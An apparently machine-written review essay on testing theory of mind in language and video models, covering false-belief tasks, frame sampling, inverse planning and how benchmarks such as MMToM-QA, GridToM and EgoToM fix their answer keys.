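# Testing theory of mind in multimodal language models with video, and how robust the reported gains are

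## Theory of mind, its tests, and how a language model takes in video

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to others and to predict their behaviour from these mental states. For example, a passer-by who sees someone patting their pockets at a locked door may infer that the person wants to get in and thinks the key is in a pocket. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades in children and non-human primates. More recently, AI researchers have tested language models for it, first with short written stories and then with video. Several groups report that extra training or other methods raise models' scores on the video tests. It is harder to establish how far higher scores reflect better reasoning about minds.

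The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. Their experiment already used video. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four thirty-second tapes of a person trying to reach bananas, froze each tape near its end, and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would give about 12. Premack and Woodruff ruled out that she had simply matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every scene contained the same objects. But they conceded that this first experiment could not exclude the possibility that she had recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that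 completed it.

Theory of mind covers more than belief and purpose. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts existing tests under seven headings taken from research on young children: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, beliefs, percepts (what another person can see or hear) and non-literal communication, which includes irony and white lies. Written tests do not cover all of these equally well. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 text questions based on the same scheme, but it leaves out percepts because those items need visual cues.

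### The false-belief task

Psychologists rely on false beliefs to test theory of mind, because anyone can report a true belief correctly by reporting the facts. In these tests, a false belief is one that no longer matches the facts, usually because the person holding it missed an event. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, although the marble is in the box. Children begin to pass such tests at around age four.

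The question about Sally calls for first-order attribution: what does one person think about the world? Second-order attribution concerns what one person thinks about another person's thoughts, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" In the basic story both questions have the same answer, so a child or a model could get the second-order question right by first-order reasoning. Researchers separate them by adding an event. In the version that *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* describes, with chocolate in place of the marble, the absent character passes a window and sees the move, and the one doing the moving does not notice. Carried over to Sally and Anne, the possibilities are these:

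| What happens | Where is the marble? | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is away during the move | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Sally stays and watches, and Anne knows it | Box | Box | Box |
| Sally watches through a window, unnoticed | Box | Box | Basket |

The version in which Sally stays and watches is a true-belief control. Anyone who gets the original right by a crude rule, such as "the person in the story is always mistaken", will get this version wrong.

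### The dispute over written tests

The dispute over theory of mind in language models began in early 2023, with models that are now several generations old. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of the stories, such as making an opaque container transparent, and GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief. Kosinski then revised the wording and added true-belief controls, so that solving one task required answering 16 prompts correctly. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the same version of GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the new wording and 20% once the controls were added, while GPT-4 scored 75% with the controls.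 Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers, since a model that gets each prompt right 95% of the time, independently, gets all 16 right only 44% of the time.

Later work broadened the comparison but did not settle whether models have theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs but weak at spotting faux pas. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, called for ruling out explanations such as associative learning one at a time, as animal researchers do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement to two different standards. Both sides can be right about the same model, because those who credit models with theory of mind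 mostly show that the answers match people's, while those who deny it mostly argue that models do not reach their answers the way people do.

### From video to answer

A video language model is a language model that receives sampled video frames, turned into tokens, together with text. Tokens are the units a language model works on. In text a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model represents each as a long list of numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye*, set out the sequence for Video-ChatGPT, an early model of this type, and many later systems keep the same outline:

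1. Software chooses a limited number of still frames from the video, often at equal intervals. This is frame sampling. Chen, Wang and colleagues took 100 frames from each video.
2. A visual encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, converts the frames into lists of numbers that summarise what they show.
3. A projection layer multiplies these lists by a matrix of learned weights. The results have the same length as the lists that stand for words, so the language model can process them as tokens.
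4. A tokenizer breaks the question into text tokens, along with any answer options or transcript, and the system joins them to the visual tokens in one sequence.
5. The language model processes the whole sequence and produces an answer.

The answer is f(P(g(V)) ⊕ T(Q)), where V is the sampled frames, Q is the question, g is the visual encoder, P is the projection, T is the tokenizer, f is the language model, and ⊕ concatenates the two token sequences.

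Two features of this design matter for tests of theory of mind. The language model f has learned a great deal from text about how families quarrel and what embarrassed people do, so it can produce a plausible answer even when the visual tokens contribute little. It also never receives the frames between the sampled ones.

A 60-second clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. A model that receives 24 of them gets one frame in 60, or one every 2.5 seconds. If a character gives a warning glance that lasts half a second, evenly spaced frames will catch it about one time in five. With 100 frames, the gap shrinks to 0.6 seconds and the odds rise to about five in six. Even a frame that catches an event may not show what is happening. In a filmed Sally-Anne scene, a still of Anne's hand in the basket looks much the same whether she is putting the marble in or taking it out, and only the frames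 before and after can show which. Sally's absence lasts longer and is easier to detect, as long as some frame also shows her leaving or coming back.

Sampling frames reduces computation. If each frame took up 256 tokens, all 1,440 frames would need 368,640 tokens, while 24 would need 6,144. The basic design also has no input for sound, so speech reaches the model only if someone supplies a transcript, and tone of voice doesn't reach it at all. Some newer models accept audio directly.

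### What a score measures

In video question answering, a model receives a video and picks or writes an answer to a question about it. Most theory-of-mind tests are multiple choice. Chen, Wang and colleagues used Social-IQ 2.0, which has 8,076 questions on 1,403 clips, with one right answer and three wrong ones per question. They illustrate the format with a scene from a Harry Potter film in which a father starts to scold some boys. The model has to choose how the boys react: they exchange a look and lower their eyes in pretended embarrassment, become defensive, beg in tears for forgiveness, or run outside. The first answer is correct. To work this out from the scene, a viewer has to notice that the father is only pretending to be angry and that the boys know it.

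Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing: 25% with four options, 50% with two. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser will usually score between 17% and 33%, so a score of 31% is little evidence of ability. The same score on several thousand questions would be clearly above chance. Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list, so for most models ToMBench shuffled the options five times and counted the most frequent choice. A score of 100% is not always the right upper reference point. The 20 graduate students who took the ToMBench test averaged 85.4%, compared with 75.3% for the best model at the time.

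Researchers often try to raise a model's score by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They give the model questions with their correct answers and adjust its weights, or a subset of them such as the projection layer, to make those answers more probable. The model may learn to make better use of faces and gaze. It may equally learn the required answer format, or the habits of the people who wrote the options, who might for example have written the right answers with more care and detail than the wrong ones. Accuracy rises in every case, so the percentage alone does not show which of these happened.

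Multiplication illustrates the difference between score and ability. Ullman imagines a machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. Hu and colleagues add a version that includes training, in which a program keeps a table of answers and someone enters the correct product every time it gets a problem wrong. Its score rises steadily without any change in its method.

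Researchers can sometimes examine directly how a language model solves a task. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this for written false-belief stories, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. They copied the output of individual attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, from one story into another and measured how the answer changed. The heads that detect when a character's belief is out of date were largely the same ones that detect when a photograph no longer matches the scene, or when a copied variable in Python code has kept its old value. A signal taken from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs at least as much as one taken from the belief stories. So this model does more than recall the endings of familiar stories, but much of its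 method is a general way of tracking outdated information. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs, and their stories came from only three templates.

Few studies of video models examine the model's internals that closely. The others can use a more practical check, which is to change the situation while keeping the underlying principle the same. Hu and colleagues cite AGENT, a test built on simulated 3D scenes, as an example. A model may train on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the shortcut is a hole in a barrier. A model that has learned only about bridges will fail the new scenes, even if it scored high on the training scenes.

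## The argument that mental states should be tested over time

Chen and colleagues make the case for video tests in a few lines. Theory of mind, they write, is "the reasoning of mental states over time", so tests need a temporal dimension, and video tasks can therefore model it more meaningfully than text. This combines three claims:

1. Mental states change as events unfold.
2. A test of theory of mind should therefore present a sequence of events.
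3. The sequence should be a video.

A critic could accept the first two points and still prefer written stories, so the third needs its own support. Chen and colleagues support it with an example in which a language model makes a mistake about a story involving a transparent box. Ullman had used this kind of story before them.

### Mental states that change

Beliefs change when people see or hear something new, and emotions can change within seconds. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally's belief stays the same while the marble moves, but time still matters because the viewer has to compare what Sally last saw with what has happened since.

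Desires usually last longer than beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how people infer mental states from movement. In the model, a person's desires stay constant during an episode, while their beliefs change with what they see. A question about what someone wants may therefore have the same answer at every point in a clip.

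*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about the goals, beliefs and next actions of people who wore cameras during everyday activities. Human participants picked the right goal from three options close to 90% of the time, but the right belief from four options only 70% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that goals are easier because they depend less on a particular moment. However, every wrong belief option was compatible with the person's true goal, which would make the belief questions harder regardless of timing.

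### Inferring beliefs and desires from a series of actions

The second claim has a formal basis in Bayesian inverse planning, a mathematical account of how an observer can work back from actions to the mental states behind them. It assumes that people choose reasonably efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied it to goals alone:

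P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each possible goal, the observer estimates how likely the actions would be if the person had that goal, and multiplies this by how plausible the goal was beforehand. This version assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the surroundings, so it leaves no room for false beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added beliefs, and the 2017 paper gives the calculation for a single action A:

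Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

B stands for the person's beliefs before and after looking around (B₀ and B₁), D for desires, P for what the person perceives and S for the situation. Read from right to left, the four factors are:

- how plausible each combination of initial belief, desire and situation was beforehand;
- what the person would perceive in that situation, which depends on line of sight;
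- how that perception would change the initial belief;
- how likely someone with the resulting belief and desire would be to act as this person did.

When there are several actions, the model updates the beliefs again at each step.

The experiments used simple animated maps of a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one animation, a student leaves the office and can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched judged that the student liked the Mexican truck best, although it was not on campus that day, and had expected to find it in the far spot.

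Two hypotheses are enough to show how the path leads to this judgement. Suppose that the student either likes Korean food best and has no view about the far spot, or likes Mexican food best, with Korean second, and believes that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. With illustrative probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Likes Korean best | Likes Mexican best and expects it in the far spot |
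|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of walking past the Korean truck | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of turning back after seeing the Lebanese truck | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.28 |
| Probability after the whole path | 14% | 86% |

The last move alone slightly favours the Korean hypothesis, by 56% to 44%, but the whole path strongly favours the Mexican one, because someone who likes Korean food best would rarely have walked past the Korean truck. An observer who saw only the final frame, with the student at the Korean truck, would probably get both the desire and the earlier belief wrong. If the choice were between Mexican and Lebanese food, only the decision to turn back would distinguish them, because walking past the Korean truck fits both preferences.

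The full model came fairly close to human judgements in the 2011 experiment. Its predictions correlated with the ratings of 16 people at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were reached only 0.67 and 0.11, so people evidently took into account what the student could see.

But the earlier part of a sequence often adds little. In the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues also tried a crude rule, that people want whatever they have just moved towards. In the first experiment, the rule's predictions correlated with human judgements at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best planning model. The planning model did clearly better only on trials designed to separate the two. In some of these, the latest moves fitted two goals equally well, but the moving figure had earlier gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it. Because of that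 detour, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

A video test can therefore use long clips and still ask questions that viewers can answer from the last moment alone. Li and colleagues found that people gained almost nothing from seeing thirty seconds of video instead of five. Test designers have to choose questions that depend on what happened earlier. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes one such type of question. In its example, a man passes a fridge without opening it, searches some kitchen cabinets and doesn't go back to the fridge. If he has been looking for salmon, he presumably thinks there is none in the fridge. His latest action, walking towards the dishwasher, would not be enough to show that.

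### Two films made of the same shots

The effect of order is easiest to see when nothing else changes, as in two short films made of the same four shots in different orders. Sally and Anne start at a table. The shot of Anne moving the marble shows only her hands, the basket and the box, so viewers can't tell from it whether Sally is still there.

| Shot | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sally puts the marble in the basket | Sally puts the marble in the basket |
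| 2 | Sally leaves the room | Anne moves the marble to the box |
| 3 | Anne moves the marble to the box | Sally leaves the room |
| 4 | Sally comes back | Sally comes back |
| Where will Sally look? | Basket | Box |

Both films end on the same frame, with Sally in the doorway and both containers closed. Nobody could work out her belief from that frame, or from all the frames if they were shuffled. The films differ in what Sally perceived, since she was at the table during the move only in Film B.

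This is a good reason to present events in order, but not to prefer video to text. Film A can be written as "Sally put the marble in the basket and left. Anne moved it to the box. Sally came back." Film B can be written as "Sally put the marble in the basket. Anne moved it to the box. Sally left, then came back." A comic strip would work equally well. A still image can also record order, as in the 2011 food-truck experiment, where a trail with arrows marked the student's route. If a model samples few frames and misses the shot of Sally leaving, text may preserve the order more reliably than video.

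Models can also do well on such questions from text alone. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces results from earlier work in which OpenAI's o1 model took a text-only version of MMToM-QA. At its highest effort setting, o1 correctly answered 95% of the belief questions, where guessing would give 50%, but only 59% of the goal questions. Jin and colleagues designed some of the questions to need both text and video, so missing visual information may explain part of that gap.

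### The transparent container

In Chen and colleagues' example, John fills a chocolate box with marbles and gives it to Kelly as a birthday present. If the box is opaque, Kelly should expect chocolates, and language models get this right. If the box is transparent, she can see the marbles, but the model still answers that she expects chocolates. Chen and colleagues argue that visual and temporal information would help with such cases.

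Ullman tested this kind of change along with seven others. The starting point was two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In the first, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. After each change, GPT-3.5 gave most of its probability to a belief that the character should not have:

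| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer about the belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
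| The containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | John thinks the cat is still in the chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is still on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is still in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

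Only three of the eight changes concern what a character can see: the transparent bag, the glass chest and the cat sitting on top. The other five involve reading, being told something, or remembering one's own actions. A film could show Sam filling the bag, but the written story already included this. Sahin and colleagues cite another set of written stories, which vary who enters, leaves, communicates or moves an object. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on the hardest of these. So language models have also failed for reasons that have little to do with vision.

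Even for the transparent bag, it is unclear whether pictures would supply what the model lacks. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) added one piece of information at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers to find the step at which GPT-4 went wrong. With two answers to choose from, it scored about 20% on the original wording. It did no better when they replaced "transparent" with "see-through" or added that anyone could see inside. Stating that the character looked at the container raised the score to about 40%, and stating that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

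Pi and colleagues checked two other explanations. A sentence of the same length in which the character recognised what the label said yielded only 27%, while one in which she visualised the contents yielded 56%. The main difficulty was therefore the step from looking at a transparent container to knowing what it holds. A film would show the popcorn and could show Sam looking at it, but no frame would show her knowledge, although a puzzled or pleased expression might be a clue to it. The first sentence already stated that the bag contained popcorn, so showing the popcorn would mostly repeat that information.

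Visual experience might also help during training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained only on language have never seen a transparent bag, which makes it harder for them to infer what a person looking at one would know. If so, a model trained on images might do better even on written tests, and researchers could use such tests to check whether the training helped.

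Even without pictures, more recent models have largely overcome the failure that Chen and colleagues describe. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, two for each change, and gave them to models that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude got full marks on the transparent-container stories, but Claude got half marks with its reasoning switched off.

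The counterpart of the glass-chest story remained hard for the four reasoning models. Only GPT-5 earned any marks on it, and it earned only half. None earned any on the stories that replace "in" with "on". De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene, which would support Chen and colleagues' view. But they tested only text, and one of Claude's answers also fits another explanation. In that story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves the flower while Adu is out. Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Claude may have failed to picture the flower in plain view, or applied a familiar pattern too quickly. Sahin and colleagues point out that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of these tasks, so people are not a perfect standard.

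### What video adds

The narrator of a written story often states what the reader would otherwise have to infer. The original story about the cat ends by stating that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". In a film, the viewer has to notice that John was absent and draw that conclusion. Experiments by Pi and colleagues show how much one such sentence can matter. GPT-4 scored about 50 percentage points higher when told that the character recognised the contents than when told only that she had looked.

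Video also contains details that a narrator might leave out or find hard to describe, such as where someone is looking, a brief expression, a pause before a reply, or an object that one person can see and another cannot. Li and colleagues compared video frames with written descriptions of the camera wearer's actions. Models got one question wrong because the description did not mention that the person was reaching for scissors. With very little context, models did noticeably better from a few frames than from a few lines of text, but with more context, the models that read the descriptions had the best scores of all for beliefs and next actions. The detailed descriptions lost some visual information, but they listed the actions, so the models did not have to recognise them.

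In some tests, the movement is the evidence. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) uses two tasks that psychologists developed for people. In the animated-triangles task, viewers infer intentions from the way abstract shapes move. Describing the movement in writing would mean choosing a verb such as "follows", "chases" or "coaxes", which would give away the answer. This is a reason to use video, and it applies equally when the viewer has to interpret a gesture or a hesitation. In the second task, the Director Task, the model must act on what another viewer can see of a shared scene, and that viewer sees fewer blocks than the model does. This task needs vision, but one still image could be enough. A test may need visual information without temporal information, or the reverse.

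Film keeps some of the narrator's influence, because a director decides where to point the camera and when to cut to a face. Chen and colleagues use a Harry Potter scene and consider one shot in it indispensable. In that shot, the mother hits the father on the arm and he changes his tone, and the film-makers made sure that viewers would see it. Footage from a wearable camera is less selective, though whoever writes the questions still decides which moments to ask about.

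### Film tests for people

Psychologists used films to test theory of mind in people long before anyone used them to test language models. Chen and colleagues treat one such test, the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC; Dziobek and colleagues, 2006), as a precedent. As *Social Cognition in Patients With Hypothalamic-Pituitary Tumors* describes it, participants watch a 15-minute film about four people who meet for dinner. The film pauses 46 times (slightly fewer in some versions) for questions about what a character is thinking, feeling or intending.

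Each question has four options. The three wrong ones represent reading too much into the situation, reading too little into it, and ignoring mental states altogether, so two people with the same total score can have different difficulties. According to *Transfer effects of animal-assisted therapy on socioemotional skills in adult inpatient rehabilitation*, the film includes first- and second-order false beliefs, deception, faux pas and sarcasm; 19 items cover verbal interaction and 16 cover nonverbal cues.

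The MASC's pauses suit the claim that mental states change, because they allow questions about a particular moment before later events reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues describe the pauses as a form of ablation, which normally means removing part of something to see what difference it makes. But a participant at the thirtieth pause has seen everything up to that point and is missing only later events. The MASC also doesn't ask people to find the scene that supports their answer, as Chen and colleagues trained their model to do.

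Some evidence suggests that the MASC picks up differences that easier tests would miss. *Hypermentalizing* reports that it detects subtle difficulties in adults with normal IQ. *Functional connectivity of the medial prefrontal cortex related to mindreading abilities* says the test avoids ceiling effects, where nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, because it is close to everyday interaction. Participants in that study averaged 10.7 out of 18 on questions about intentions, with scores from 3 to 15. Written tests now have a ceiling problem with language models. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 made only one partial mistake across a set of established written tests.

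These findings show that the MASC is harder and more sensitive than a simple false-belief story, but not that film is the reason. The MASC also has longer and more complicated social situations, and its wrong options represent plausible mistakes. To isolate the effect of film, researchers would have to show one group the film, give another a careful written account of the same dinner, and ask both groups the same questions.

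### Perception errors and reasoning errors

The MASC includes six control questions that do not concern mental states. In the study that found no ceiling effect, participants got an average of 4.9 of them right, so even people sometimes lose track of what is happening in a film. Models face the same difficulty. A model that answers "box" after watching Film A may have missed Sally's departure (a perception error) or registered it but failed to conclude that she missed the move (a reasoning error), and the score does not distinguish between the two.

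Suppose one model notices the decisive event 60% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time, while another has these figures reversed. Each gets both steps right in 54% of cases. If they guess among four options in the remaining cases, both will score about 66%. On a written version that states the events clearly, the first would score about 93% and the second 70%. Training that improved only the first model's ability to notice events could raise its video score considerably without changing how it reasons about minds.

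Some researchers therefore present the same events in more than one form. Jin and colleagues provide video-only, text-only and combined conditions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses the same three conditions for GridToM, a version of the Sally-Anne task. Its video condition gives models seven frames, four of which show key moments. Choosing the key frames in advance reduces the risk that a model fails because sampling skipped the decisive event. If a model succeeds with text but fails with video, the problem is probably perception. If it fails with both, better vision alone will probably not be enough. The comparison works only if the text describes just the visible events, because a sentence such as "Sally does not know about the move" would also give the model the inference it is supposed to make.

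A model may also make little use of the images it receives. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on tasks that required communicating through nonverbal signals, with 200 trials per model. Changing the visual input made almost no difference to one small model, MiniCPM-8B, which seemed to rely mainly on what it had learned from language. Another, InternVL-8B, produced better signals without the images.

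## How a video test fixes the right answer about a mental state

A video can show Sally leaving the room and coming back, but not what she believes when she returns. The author of a written story can decide what she believes, but people who build video tests need another source for the answer key. They have used four: the internal state of a simulator, the record of a video game, what the filmed person later did, and the judgement of people who watched. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well loses the mark, and one that reasons badly may gain it.

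Researchers can check an answer key from any of the four sources by giving the questions to people who have not seen the key. If these people mostly choose the keyed answers, the key at least matches what human viewers conclude from the same material. Human accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a way to check the key as well as a standard for judging models.

### Simulated people

Jin and colleagues built MMToM-QA with VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of household activity. The test has 600 two-option questions about 134 videos, each showing one character searching a home for everyday objects. The videos average 1,462 frames and 36 actions, and each comes with a written description of the home and the character's actions. The simulator records the character's goal, what every container holds and what the character believes each one holds, so nobody has to guess these from the footage.

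In one clip, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and walks on. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is the better answer, because she could have picked up the glass as she passed it.

Many of the questions are hypothetical, so the simulator does not settle every answer. For example, if Jennifer has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet she is about to open? The answer marked correct is yes, whatever goal the program gave her, because someone looking for a cupcake has little reason to open a cabinet she believes has none. Such answers assume, as inverse planning does, that people act reasonably efficiently. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only that one option is much more likely than the other. On a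 sample of 120 questions, 180 online participants averaged 93% agreement with the answer key.

Because designers know the facts exactly, they can change one and see how the answers change. In one type of question, the object is in the container that the character is about to open, and in another it is not. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, got 94% of the first type right and 13% of the second. These separate scores show that it consistently gave the object's true location when asked about the character's belief. This error isn't visible in the average of 53.5%, which looks like guessing.

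*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family of simulators for scenes with two characters, who may help each other, hinder each other or act independently. It has 900 three-option questions about 225 interactions. Adding a second character means the same events can have more explanations. In one example, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have known where the beer was and wanted to help, or she may have wanted to mislead him and sent him to the right place by mistake.

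A viewer cannot decide between these from the behaviour alone, so Shi and colleagues fix two of three things and ask about the third: what Mary believes about the beer, whether she wants to help or hinder John, and what she thinks John wants. The conversation makes clear that she knows he wants the beer. If the question also includes the premise that she has been trying to hinder him, she must have thought that the beer was not on the coffee table. This gives every question a definite answer, but the question also contains part of what a viewer would normally have to work out.

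Even so, the models of 2024 did poorly. LLaVA 1.6 34B, an open model, answered 93.6% of the belief questions correctly but only 37% of those about helping and hindering and 28% of those about what one character thinks the other wants. Guessing would give 33%. Most models could correctly answer belief questions that assumed a helpful character but failed on those that assumed a hostile one. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of the actions, its score rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%, so failure to recognise the actions was not the main cause of its errors.

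Even when a simulator records where every object is, it can be unclear what a character noticed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* raises this problem with MMToM-QA, where the video alone does not show whether the character saw a particular plate. GridToM removes this doubt by using a simpler world, in which two agents move through three rooms on a flat grid and a closed door blocks all perception of what lies beyond it. Its 1,296 video-text pairs come from 27 maps with varied starting positions, directions and routes. Each story has a true-belief version and a false-belief version, and a typical question is what an agent believes about events in another room when that room's door was open or shut.

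On GridToM, twelve human participants made almost no mistakes when they had both video and text. GPT-4o answered every first-order false-belief question correctly but only 6% of the true-belief ones. It apparently treated almost every story as the classic false-belief story, in which somebody misses the crucial event. GPT-4V made the opposite error on MMToM-QA. GridToM also counts how often a model gets both versions of the same story right.

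This precision has drawbacks. When people had only the video, they got both versions right 85% of the time, even though the researchers had explained the rules about doors. Some found it unnatural that an agent perceives everything through an open doorway. A real person beside an open door may be looking the other way. Simulated characters also have only the mental states that programmers give them, which in these three tests are goals, beliefs and intentions to help or hinder. Jin and colleagues partly addressed the artificial behaviour by having three people steer the character through two new apartments, which yielded another 120 questions. But these people were still searching for household objects, which gave them no reason to feel emotions such as embarrassment.

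### A game with several storylines

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes its clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a narrative game in which the player's choices lead to different scenes. The test has 532 questions with six options each, and the median clip lasts 85 seconds. Unlike an ordinary film, which has only one storyline, the game has alternative branches, and recordings of many playthroughs cover them. Questions about what would have happened otherwise can therefore be answered by watching another recording. The game also tracks trust between characters and provides a flowchart of each chapter.

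In one scene, a negotiator can send a police helicopter away or let it stay. One question is what would most directly follow if he refused to send it away. The answer key follows the game's branch where he refuses, in which the other character becomes more agitated. GPT-4o drew on knowledge of real police operations and chose an option about the rotor's downwash. Huang and colleagues count this as an error and instruct models to ignore outside knowledge. The downwash might also matter in a real stand-off, so the key is a more reliable guide to what the game's writers decided than to how people would behave.

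The game records events and relationships better than inner states. Huang and colleagues could look up 56% of the answers on the screen or in the flowchart, but had to derive the rest from the script, including 57% of the answers about intentions and 66% of those about emotions. For 21 questions about moral dilemmas, the right answer is the one most players chose, so it describes the players rather than anyone in the scene.

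A model may also be able to answer some relationship questions by reading the screen, without understanding the scene. The game displays a notice when a relationship improves or worsens, and the answers to 41.5% of the relationship questions come from such notices within the clip. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model that received the full video with sound, beat GPT-4o on relationships by 83% to 55%. Yet GPT-4o, an older model that received 32 silent frames, did slightly better on intentions and clearly better on next actions and emotions. The notices might help explain this pattern, because a notice that stays up for a second or two can fall between frames when 32 frames cover 85 seconds. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro without sound, which lowered its score by about six percentage points, but hiding the notices would better test whether it relies on them.

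Another risk is that models already know the game, because many guides to it are online. Huang and colleagues changed names in the text, so that the character Connor became "Agent Alpha", but the clips still have the game's faces and voices. They also used Gemini models to select clips and write questions, which may favour other Gemini models.

The human participants were five of the researchers, one of whom had played the game. Nobody answered a question whose key they had checked. Across all categories, they got 89% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 73%. They were unanimous on only 26 of the 50 questions that all five answered, but the majority agreed with the key on 49. Individual viewers evidently miss things in these clips, but a group usually arrives at the keyed answer.

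### What the person did next

Li and colleagues built EgoToM from 785 unscripted clips in Ego4D, a large collection of footage from wearable cameras. Human narrators had already described the wearers' actions with timestamps. GPT-4-Turbo was given the narration of a whole five-minute clip and selected a point at which the wearer moved on to something new. As the correct answers, it wrote down the wearer's goal, the next three actions and the belief that led to them. It wrote the wrong options using only the narration up to that point. People and models taking the test see the footage up to the same point and must work out what the wearer wants, believes or will do.

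Automatic filters and a manual check left 351 goal, 334 belief and 354 action questions. In one belief question, a person is working on a lawn mower. One option is that they think there is too little oil, but earlier footage of them checking the tank rules this out.

The person's next actions are recorded, and their goal often becomes clear from what they end up making. Later events are weaker evidence for the person's belief, which a language model inferred. In an example that Li and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the stated belief is that the thread is too thick for the eye of the needle. But the person might have done the same if the thread had been frayed or too long, and nobody asked the people wearing the cameras what they believed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wearer can reasonably hold several beliefs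 at once, and they tried to remove questions in which a wrong option was partly right.

Both people and models did best on goals. People got about 90% of the goal questions right, 77% of those on next actions and 70% of those on beliefs. Most models exceeded 80% on goals when they had enough context, but none got much above 50% on next actions or beliefs. The number of options explains little of these differences. Goal questions have three options instead of four because Li and colleagues deleted GPT-4-Turbo's repeated suggestions that the wearer was preparing a tutorial or a competition. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, people still get 85 for goals, 69 for next actions and 60 for beliefs. A model with 80% on goals and 50% on beliefs gets 70 for goals and 33 for beliefs.

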